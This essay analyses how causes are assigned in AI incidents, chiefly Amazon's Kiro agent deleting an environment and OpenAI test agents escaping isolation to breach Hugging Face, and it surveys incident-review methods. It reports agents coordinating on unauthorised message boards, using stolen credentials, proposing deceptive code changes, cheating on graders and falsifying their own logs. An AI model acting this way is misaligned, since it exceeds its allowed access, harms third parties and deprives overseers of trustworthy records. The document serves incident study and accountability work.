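On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered the same afternoon. During this "flash crash", more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 percent away from their values moments earlier, according to the official report quoted by TraderPlanet. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote in the report that the market was already volatile and short of buyers when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company used an algorithm designed to account for 9 percent of trading volume.

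People summarised the report in different ways. CNNMoney's headline, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), attributes the crash to the software, while the Associated Press headline, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010), attributes it to the company using the software. Bart Chilton, a member of the futures commission, wrote that "there was no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he listed bad economic news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers before mentioning the algorithm, and added that other traders had then spread the disruption between markets.

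Both headlines fit Mill's observation that people name the event that completes a set of conditions. The market had been nervous all day, and the sell order came last. The experiments are less helpful in choosing between the trader and the program. In the bank-hack stories, people rated a human who gave an order as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out, which would favour the trader. But the company had only ordered a sale, so the comparison is loose. Both headlines can also be explained without selection bias, since "sparked" and "triggered" are reasonable words for an event that sets off others, and a headline has little room for background conditions.

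According to CNNMoney, the report made no specific policy recommendations for preventing another crash, although a joint advisory committee would consider the report and make recommendations of its own. So a duty to name something fixable does not explain why the report emphasized the sell order.

Waddell & Reed, the fund company that the media widely identified as the seller, defended itself in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, saying that trades of that size "normally are absorbed easily in the market". Abnormal inflation implies that readers who accepted this would see the sale as less of a cause. But an ordinary order can still contribute to a crash when there are few buyers. The company also said that the price had risen during its trade, which suggested that the trade was not driving the price down. This argument is more relevant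 to the but-for test, although a temporary rise is only weak evidence because the price might have risen further without the sale.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, and alleged that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. Academic researchers have disagreed about how much his orders, the fund's sale and high-speed trading each mattered. Even unbiased journalists in 2010 could not have compared Sarao's role with the fund's, because the official report had not identified him.

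### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

In December 2025, an Amazon service that helps customers track their cloud spending was down for about 13 hours in one part of mainland China. The *Financial Times* later reported, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the outage. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

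Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. The statement does not describe what Kiro did, so it neither confirms nor denies the deletion.

No third party appears in these accounts. Amazon built the agent, employed its user and ran the service that failed. It could therefore fix every known contributing cause, but it also had an interest in protecting the reputation of a tool it wanted developers to use.

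If the newspaper's account is right, the access settings and the agent's decision were both but-for causes of the deletion. Narrower access would have prevented it, as would a different decision by Kiro. Amazon's point about other tools shows that the settings were dangerous whoever used them, but not that the AI made no difference. Naming only the user's error would have been selective, but adding "not AI" rules out another contributor, which would be false if Kiro chose to delete the environment.

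There are still good practical reasons to emphasise access, the same ones as with the broad key in the data loss. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This was sensible, but it points to a contributor that the phrase "user error" leaves out. Before the outage, one person's mistake could apparently expose a live system without a colleague having to check it.

The statement leaves some questions unanswered. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. So either someone changed that setting, someone approved the deletion, or the default failed. Each would need a different fix. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI at least once a week. Such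 a target could encourage people to give agents too much freedom, but nothing published links it to this outage.

The bank-hack experiments suggest that readers would see Kiro as the main cause, since it reportedly chose the harmful action itself. The Engadget headline *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also names AI as the cause. But the access settings were abnormal too, so the experiments on norms could equally explain why Amazon chose to name those. When every contributor departs from some norm, the theory can explain whichever one an author names, so this case is a weak test of it.

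AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both versions, with Kiro in the title and Amazon's objection in the description.

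## One incident, several accounts: OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, outside researchers, security specialists, policy writers and the state of California have all published accounts of why it happened. The accounts agree on most of the facts but name different causes, so they can be used to compare how different reviewers explain the same event. This comparison is less controlled than an experiment because the reviewers also differed in what they knew, what they had to decide and what they stood to lose.

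### The contributors

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI had given each agent its own closed environment with no direct internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack. By 13 July, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

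At least six other factors contributed to this. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at difficult work and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The tasks mattered as well. In its technical report, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

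For these tests, OpenAI had also switched off the filters its products use to block risky hacking requests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It did not run the monitors that check the models' written reasoning either.

Staff had seen warnings for about six weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. OpenAI repaired the service, which also erased the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had built a new board by the next day.

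The last two factors involve third parties. The shared service, developed by another company, and Hugging Face's systems both had previously unknown flaws. Some Hugging Face users had also left their credentials exposed on the internet.

The decision to resume passes the but-for test most clearly, since the attack grew out of runs that started after it. It is less clear that the missing monitors pass. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But that is the system it had in late August, after weeks of studying the incident. An alert would also have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it, and the June alert did not lead anyone to stop the test.

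Perhaps no single agent was necessary for the incident. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had started another about five hours earlier. Another agent found 14 exposed credentials, so securing only one of them would probably have changed nothing. The agents as a group pass the but-for test, because the incident would not have happened without them. Most individual agents, and most of the users who exposed a credential, probably fail it.

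### How the accounts rank them

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the incident and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It mentioned the reduced safeguards, the flaw in the other company's software and the use of stolen credentials, but not the warnings to its own staff.

Brief summaries named even fewer contributors. Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), attributes the breach to a single model rather than a combination. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), states that the AI system's "malfunction" led directly to the attack. That word assumes that the agents didn't function as they should, although OpenAI had deliberately removed some of their usual controls.

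OpenAI's August blog post attributes the incident "primarily" to the internal research model. It names four patterns of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departed from the goals OpenAI had set): cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It lists the missing safeguards as another factor and says that weaknesses in the company's response to early warnings "also contributed".

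The technical report, published the same day, gives a narrower explanation of the agents' behaviour. It attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", consisting of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This explanation omits the decisions that staff made after a warning, although the report describes them elsewhere.

In September, OpenAI changed its emphasis again. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The July post had already called for better alignment, so the change was smaller than this account suggests.

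Other writers focus mainly on the company. Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the design of the test environment, in which supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared service. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, concentrates on how OpenAI handled the warnings. Different teams saw the same activity as odd model behaviour, suspicious network traffic or a broken service, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests put these observations together.

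Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe "a 64-day sequence of operational failures". It runs from the first sighting of a message board on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last active copy of the research model. (This is a different group from the one that ran the mock trials on legal fault.)

| Account | Agents' behaviour | Unsolved tasks and persistence | Test design, safeguards and monitoring | Staff's response to warnings | Outside flaws and exposed credentials |
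|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Main cause | Models "hyperfocused" | Reduced safeguards mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| OpenAI, August | Main cause | Key contributors | Contributing | Contributing | Mentioned |
| METR, August | Main subject | Contributing | Safeguards outside its scope | Outside its scope | Described |
| Horatau, August | To be expected in such an environment | Mentioned | Main cause | Contributing | Mentioned |
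| Singh, September | Result of conditions OpenAI set | Persistence mentioned | Contributing | Main concern | Little weight |
| Nguyen and colleagues, November | Result of human decisions | Absent from their timeline | Main cause | Main cause | Mentioned |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

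All these writers could accept the same list of contributing factors. In the accounts in the table, none of them puts the outside software flaws or the exposed credentials first, or denies that the agents carried out the attack. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether to name the agents or the company as the main cause.

### What METR could and could not examine

METR's report runs to 91 pages and OpenAI's technical report to 37, according to Fortune (2026). METR and Redwood wrote about the agents because that was what OpenAI had agreed to let them study. A reader who judged each contributing factor's importance by how much investigators had written about it would probably conclude that the agents' behaviour mattered most, whether or not it did.

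OpenAI chose the period METR's report would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, and what the agents did, thought, concealed and shared. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. Because of these exclusions, the report does not assess whether OpenAI should have approved a restart on 7 July, only that it did.

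The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose during training and whether it belonged to a broader pattern, so readers cannot learn from this report whether it was rare. However, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, though they had originally planned for two. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Because time was short, they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

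The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR warns that such summaries may be too charitable about the agents' motives, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. It is hard to correct for both errors, because the first would understate the agents' causal role and the second would overstate it.

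The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch any reviewer lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those examined. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler changes. This weakens one apparent advantage of AI incidents over accidents involving people, because reviewers can't rely on a log to establish what an agent did if the agent was able to edit it.

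OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

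None of this makes the report unreliable on the questions it addresses. It is the best evidence of how the agents worked together, and it corrected an earlier belief about their motive. In July, OpenAI thought the models were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI graded the test. Many agents had already obtained answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would check their method.

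### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Singh objects that describing the agents as "going rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up giving the company a defence.

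The phrase "went rogue" is hard to avoid even for OpenAI's critics. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a *New York Times* story about executives who ignored employees' concerns. Its opening places those concerns months before OpenAI's artificial intelligence "went rogue".

Supporters of the phrase can point to evidence that the agents' choices made a difference. METR found that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, and most joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. But some refused, including one whose reasoning OpenAI quotes. It called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Agents in much the same conditions behaved differently, so the conditions alone did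 not determine what each of them did.

The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles Vaid's finding that agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Calling such an agent "rogue" is misleading if the word suggests that it acted on its own initiative.

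Nguyen and colleagues are right that human decisions shaped the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. But a factor is still a cause even if something else caused it. If a company trains an employee badly and the employee then makes a mistake, both the training and the mistake contribute to the result.

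*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the attack as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators had not intended. On this reading, the agents did more of what their training had encouraged rather than rebelling against it, so both their behaviour and OpenAI's training belong in the explanation. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's postmortem similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

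The practical argument against the phrase is stronger than the causal one. A court can order OpenAI to monitor its tests but can't order a model to behave better. So an inquiry deciding what the company must change should examine the company's decisions, even if the agents' behaviour was equally necessary for the breach.

Whether calling its agents rogue protects OpenAI depends on what else readers know. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hack story, participants rated the careless developer as slightly more of a cause than the AI that chose the crime. This suggests that readers who know about the ignored warnings will not excuse OpenAI just because of the label. Readers of the July coverage, who did not know about the warnings, had much less reason to consider the company a cause.

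### What norms explain

These accounts are a weak test of abnormal inflation because, as with Amazon's outage, nearly every contributor departed from some norm. Most of the accounts do appear to fit it. OpenAI names agents that went beyond their instructions, and its critics name staff who let a test continue after it had set off a security alert.

Two contributing factors that broke no rule provide a better test. One was that the task was impossible. This was not unusual, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. The other was the model's persistence, which OpenAI had trained into it. If people neglect whatever seems normal, they should pay little attention to either factor.

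The timeline that Nguyen and colleagues compiled matches this prediction. Its first three entries are failures by OpenAI's staff, the fourth describes the breach and the slow shutdown, and the unsolved tasks do not appear. OpenAI's accounts do not match the prediction, since they treat difficult tasks and persistence as key causes of the incident. OpenAI may have emphasized these causes to avoid blame, because nobody looks culpable for setting a hard test or building a diligent model. But it also had good evidence that the tasks mattered. Agents stuck on unsolved tasks dominated the message board, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to join it.

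People also disagree about what was normal. Singh draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which describes how engineers came to accept technical problems after repeatedly judging the risks manageable. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Staff who ran hacking tests every week may have seen a June alert about an agent probing a network as expected behavior, while an outsider reading about it in August saw an obvious reason to stop.

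OpenAI's spokesperson argued that the lawsuit singled out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This makes the agents' behaviour sound ordinary, whereas the technical report had called the incident an "outlier scenario". Both claims can be true if each behaviour is common and only the combination is rare.

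Later disclosures made the combination look less rare. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier incident, not disclosed by OpenAI, in which a group of its agents took over a wiki in a very similar sequence of events. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

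If such behaviour was common, the agents' conduct in July was statistically less abnormal, and OpenAI more clearly fell short of what a careful company ought to do by not preparing for it. Both would lead people to see the company as more of a cause. That judgment need not be biased, since a company has more reason to guard against something it has already seen happen.

Causal supersession could explain why the third parties receive so little attention. The breach depended on flaws in outside software and at least some exposed credentials, unless the agents would have found another way in. But the agents' attack and OpenAI's handling of the warnings were much more flagrant, and may have drawn attention away from both. A simpler explanation is that software flaws and leaked passwords are common, and most of the writers wanted to know what OpenAI should have done.

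Nguyen and colleagues fear that a focus on the agents' misconduct will make the company seem less of a cause, which is in effect a prediction of supersession. California's complaint does not support that prediction, because it describes models that "cheat on tasks", try to deceive their monitors and attack third parties, and uses this against the company that built them. Most experiments on supersession involved two people who were each responsible for their own conduct. The effect may be weaker, or reverse, when one contributor made the other and was supposed to control it. The bank-hack study cannot settle this, because it did not vary the AI's behaviour while holding the developer's conduct fixed.

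### Other reasons the accounts differ

New evidence explains part of the shift in blame from the agents to the company. The public did not learn about the June alert until OpenAI's August report. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the attack because they thought the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Someone who blamed the agents in July and the executives in October may have changed their mind simply because they had learned more.

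But several specialists named different causes within days of reading the same report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the warnings that OpenAI had missed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article described a failure of alignment as much as of security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treated the breach as a failure of incident response, and Horatau named the test environment. New evidence cannot explain these differences, because all four were discussing the report OpenAI had published that week.

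Professional outlook probably explains why the answers differ. They resemble what Lundberg and colleagues would expect from investigators who use different manuals, since each writer looked for the kind of failure that people in their field know how to prevent. Horatau is open about this and proposes treating the breach like any other security incident, "ignoring the AI part". That is reasonable in an article for security engineers, who can redesign a test environment but cannot retrain a model. The title, *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, makes a stronger claim than the article itself, in which Horatau accepts that most of what the agents achieved was "a joint property of the model and an environment it ran in".

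Both sides of the lawsuit have a legal interest in how the incident is explained. California can sue OpenAI but not a model, and it is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Its lawyers would have had to cite the company's conduct whatever they thought of the agents. OpenAI, in turn, has legal reasons to call the incident unexpected. By the time it published its August report, it had already hired outside lawyers and technical experts to assist them, before California announced an investigation in September.

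OpenAI seems to have worded its August technical report more cautiously than the blog post it published the same day. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" with the benefit of hindsight. In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have". With "should", OpenAI concedes that it fell short of a standard, and not only that events might have gone differently.

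Both phrases refer to hindsight, which is a problem in judging what OpenAI's staff should have known. Nguyen and colleagues' entry for 27 June describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. METR counted that traffic on the board that agents built in July, after OpenAI had erased the earlier one. The on-call staff could not have seen it in June, so the entry makes their decision look worse than the evidence supports. The staff did know that agents were using a message board and probing the network, which may have been reason enough to stop the test.

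The phrase "entirely foreseeable" raises the same difficulty. The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance. The company as a whole could therefore have had enough information to foresee the attack even if no one person did. This distinction may not matter much in a lawsuit against the company, but it matters a great deal to a reviewer deciding whether to name an individual.

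These explanations overlap too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of norms. Abnormal inflation could explain why OpenAI emphasized its agents, but so could its legal interests and the professional outlook of people who train models. Abnormal inflation could also explain why critics emphasized management, as could their interest in accountability and the evidence that emerged after July. Nobody has asked people with no stake to read the same facts and choose a cause.

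### What OpenAI kept on record

OpenAI's August accounts open with claims about a single model, but they deserve credit for disclosing the May observation, the June alert, the advice not to stop the test and the decision to resume. OpenAI also acknowledges in them that it had not applied its strongest safeguards, and the blog post states that "this incident should never have occurred". By comparison, Amazon's statement about the Kiro outage denied that AI was a cause at all.

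The planned fixes also cover much more than the model. OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its tests, monitoring of the models' reasoning, training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, and clearer rules about who can halt a run or approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the system had classed the June alert as severe, the on-call staff would probably have had to stop the test under this rule.

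Much of the case against OpenAI rests on these disclosures. Singh cites the technical report for the June decision, and Nguyen and colleagues built their timeline largely from the company's account. Because OpenAI had recorded the other contributors, its critics could reject its choice of cause without disputing its facts. But they still relied on a record that OpenAI had compiled, and only newspaper reporting added the employees' emails.

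The shorter accounts leave out more. In its September summary, OpenAI attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and refers readers to the technical report for the evidence. That explanation is consistent with the August findings, but it omits that OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the agents two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

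## Methods meant to correct the choice of cause

Several methods are meant to keep every contributor on record, as OpenAI's August reports largely did, and others are meant to change how reviewers choose among contributors. Researchers have tested a few of these methods on people who investigate accidents or act on the resulting reports. Some of the best-known methods rest on plausible reasoning but have little or no trial evidence.

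### Remedies that researchers have tested

The style of a report can change what its readers want to fix. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same real accident and asked them to propose corrective actions. The original report told a single story centred on workers' errors. The second listed strengths and weaknesses in five parts of the job, such as the daily briefing and the tools. The third printed each person's account word for word, even where accounts conflicted, and listed the constraints they described as contributing factors.

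Readers of the original version aimed 27.6 percent of their proposed actions at the people involved, for example by retraining them. The share was 8 percent among readers of the version about the parts of the job and 5.2 percent among readers of the version with several accounts. Only readers of the original version proposed punishment, which they did in four actions.

The two new versions also contained facts that the original had left out, so the study cannot separate the effect of style from the effect of content. Heraghty and colleagues reply that a report's style largely determines which facts its writer includes. That may be true, but a writer still can't learn from the study whether to change the wording or gather more facts. The statistical test treated 295 proposals as independent, although each person had made about three. The study also did not examine whether the proposed fixes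 would work, so the proposals may not have been better just because fewer of them were aimed at people.

Listing contributing factors instead of a single root cause is meant to counter causal supersession. The vendor's storage arrangement stays in the report even if the engineer's breach makes it seem less important. The evidence on such lists is mixed. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports a trial of a structured witness form on ten offshore cases. The form drew out more information than the companies' original reports, but some of it may not have been relevant, and a second look without the form might also have found more.

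The checklist in *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* had the opposite effect, making investigators less accurate and more inclined to blame the worker. This may be because the offshore form prompted people to supply more evidence, while the checklist let them classify the evidence they already had. If so, an incident form should include an open question, such as what could have stopped the delete command, instead of a box for "agent error".

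Training on tunnel vision, the tendency to settle on a suspect early and then look for supporting evidence, has produced one encouraging result. MacLean gave some participants in the tyre experiment a short lesson on it and found that the lesson reduced the effect of a bad safety record on both students and professionals. But only 16 of the 39 professionals took the lesson, and they were divided between two versions of the case, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also can't show whether the lesson would still help months later.

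The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Understanding Tunnel Vision* states that education alone cannot prevent tunnel vision. This is compatible with MacLean's result, since a lesson can reduce a bias without removing it. Training in which MacLean and Schael had professionals separate facts from opinions did not change the professionals' causal judgments. A warning about a specific error may work better than general advice to be careful, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

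Withholding irrelevant background is meant to keep poor track records and unrelated breaches from influencing reviewers. A colleague who will not decide the cause removes this material from the file, and the reviewers see it only after they have listed the contributors. The evidence is indirect. In the checklist experiment, an unsafe history influenced participants' conclusions, so withholding it should remove that influence, but the experiment did not test a procedure for deciding what to withhold.

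That decision is easy for the engineer's missed course on expense claims but harder for the policy against broad keys, which the company needs when deciding how to treat the engineer. Reviewers could receive the policy after finishing the list. The agent's past error rate is worth including only if the logs are incomplete.

### Remedies that remain plausible

An independent second team would show whether the named cause depends on who carried out the review. MacLean's results indicate how much this could help, since one group's first answers had a standard deviation of 29 points. If a company averaged the answers of n independent reviewers, the spread of that average would be

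29 / √n

Using four reviewers would halve the spread to 14.5 points but would not reduce the 42-point effect of the safety record, because all four would have read the same file. A second team therefore needs to gather its own evidence as well as reach its own conclusion. If the two teams name different causes, publishing both answers is more informative than averaging them.

Canada's Department of Justice applied a similar idea to criminal cases in 2005 by recommending that the functions of police and prosecutors be kept separate, as MacLean describes. Nobody has measured whether a second team makes accident reports more accurate. A second team would probably expose disagreement, since the engineers studied by In and colleagues often marked different steps in the same agent log.

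Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to avoid searching for a root cause at all. It treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. For the data loss, a reviewer would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Define the loss and the hazard, here a deletion that nobody can reverse, and the limits that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the "control structure", which shows who or what could restrain each part of the system. Managers set policy, engineers grant keys, the storage system accepts or rejects commands, and the vendor keeps backups.
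3. For each part, establish its responsibilities, what it did, and why that made sense given the information available.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as the lack of any routine for asking the vendor how it stores backups.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

CAST is meant to counter the tendency to name the last event or the most obvious breach as the cause. It also makes it harder to stop at the first familiar cause, because the reviewer has to examine every part of the diagram. But the reviewer still decides how far the diagram extends, and the report will leave out the vendor if the diagram does.

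The closest trial, by Heraghty and colleagues, used a different systems method and tested readers instead of investigators. Investigators may also reach different findings when they use the same method. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway studied such individual differences in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*.

Blameless postmortems are common in software companies. Their writers assume that everyone involved acted reasonably on the information they had, and describe decisions without accusing anyone. This is meant to encourage staff to speak openly and to stop blame from distorting the choice of cause. How well it prevents that distortion depends on which explanation of the norm effect is correct. If Alicke is right that people exaggerate a wrongdoer's causal role to justify blame, reducing blame should improve causal judgments. If the effect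 comes from imagining alternatives, the benefit should be smaller, because a reviewer can imagine an engineer granting a narrower key just as easily when the engineer is unnamed.

If the no-blame rule protects only employees, an AI agent may become the one contributor that a writer can criticise freely. A company could avoid this by describing the agent's command the same way as the engineer's decision, including what the agent had been shown and why the live database resembled a test copy. No trial has tested whether blameless reviews change which cause people name, with or without an AI involved.

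### Sharing responsibility by formula

Some formulas replace the choice of a single cause with a number for each contributor, and take no account of norms. One is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group achieves together. Imagine adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and noting which one completes the harm:

share = orders in which the factor completes the harm / all possible orders

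The data loss required all three of the command, the broad access and the shared storage, so the loss occurs only when the last one is added. Each is last in two of the six possible orders and so receives a one-third share.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on this factor. If a candidate wins a vote 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others must switch before one supporter's vote matters, so each has a degree of 1/6.

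All three contributors to the data loss have a degree of 1, because the loss already depended on each of them. The degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. If two redundant agents had both issued the delete command, each would have a degree of 1/2, because the loss would depend on either command only if the other were absent.

The next table compares the measures on three versions of the incident. In the last version, the agent consists of a planner, a checker and an executor, and the loss would not have happened unless all three had made a mistake.

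| Contributor | One agent | Two redundant agents | Agent in three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: each agent or part | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| Shapley: broad access | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| Shapley: shared storage | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| Degree: each agent or part | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Degree: broad access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree: shared storage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither measure changes if a company policy forbids broad keys, so both avoid abnormal inflation. But the Shapley value depends on how finely the writer divides the contributors. The AI receives a third of the responsibility when it is listed as one agent, but three fifths when its three parts are listed separately, even though the incident is the same. In the bank-hack experiment, naming the AI's parts made the human user seem less of a cause, and a Shapley calculation could produce the same distortion.

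Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids that problem, but it gives every contributor the same score when the harm required all of them. The equal scores are accurate but of little help to a reviewer who has to rank the contributors.

Both formulas need a correct causal model. Suppose the agent would have found another key on the company's systems if the engineer had given it a narrow one. The engineer's degree of responsibility then falls from 1 to 1/2. Reviewers who disagree about whether the agent would have found the other key will calculate different answers, and the exact fractions may make that judgment look more certain than it was.

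The formulas also ignore how hard each contributor is to fix. They treat an access key that is easy to replace the same as an agent's error that is hard to correct, and they do not show which contributor is most likely to cause another loss.

Computer scientists have applied these ideas to groups of agents that make a series of decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found that the Shapley value does not always give agents an incentive to perform better, and that a related measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame. In 2022, they extended Chockler and Halpern's approach to agents that each see only part of a situation, and argued that the approach should account for how one agent's action depends on another's. Such dependence matters in cases like Vaid's cheating agents, but their evidence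 comes from mathematics and simulations and does not show that the formulas would help incident reviewers choose better fixes.

### What a report needs to contain

None of these methods can recover a contributor that nobody recorded. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework that sorts possible causes into three groups and links each to the evidence needed to check it:

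- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use, including the task, the tools and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing an action or carrying it out.

In the data loss incident, mistaking a live database for a test copy is an error of understanding. The key's broad access is a contextual factor, since the framework lists excessive access to tools as one. The shared backup is harder to place because it explains why the loss was permanent, and the framework mainly helps explain the agent's actions.

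Ezell and colleagues also have no group for an organisation's decisions. They describe an aviation system with separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, but their own groups centre on the agent. A reviewer could therefore record that the agent had too much access without asking who approved that access. Sidhu and colleagues partly fill this gap by recommending that companies preserve records of safeguards, oversight, approvals and escalation routes.

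Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a report should include from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report should give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, basic information about each tool, and activity logs with private details removed. The company should keep complete inputs and outputs with timestamps, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. It should also record how the agent gained access. In the data loss, that record would point to the engineer's key.

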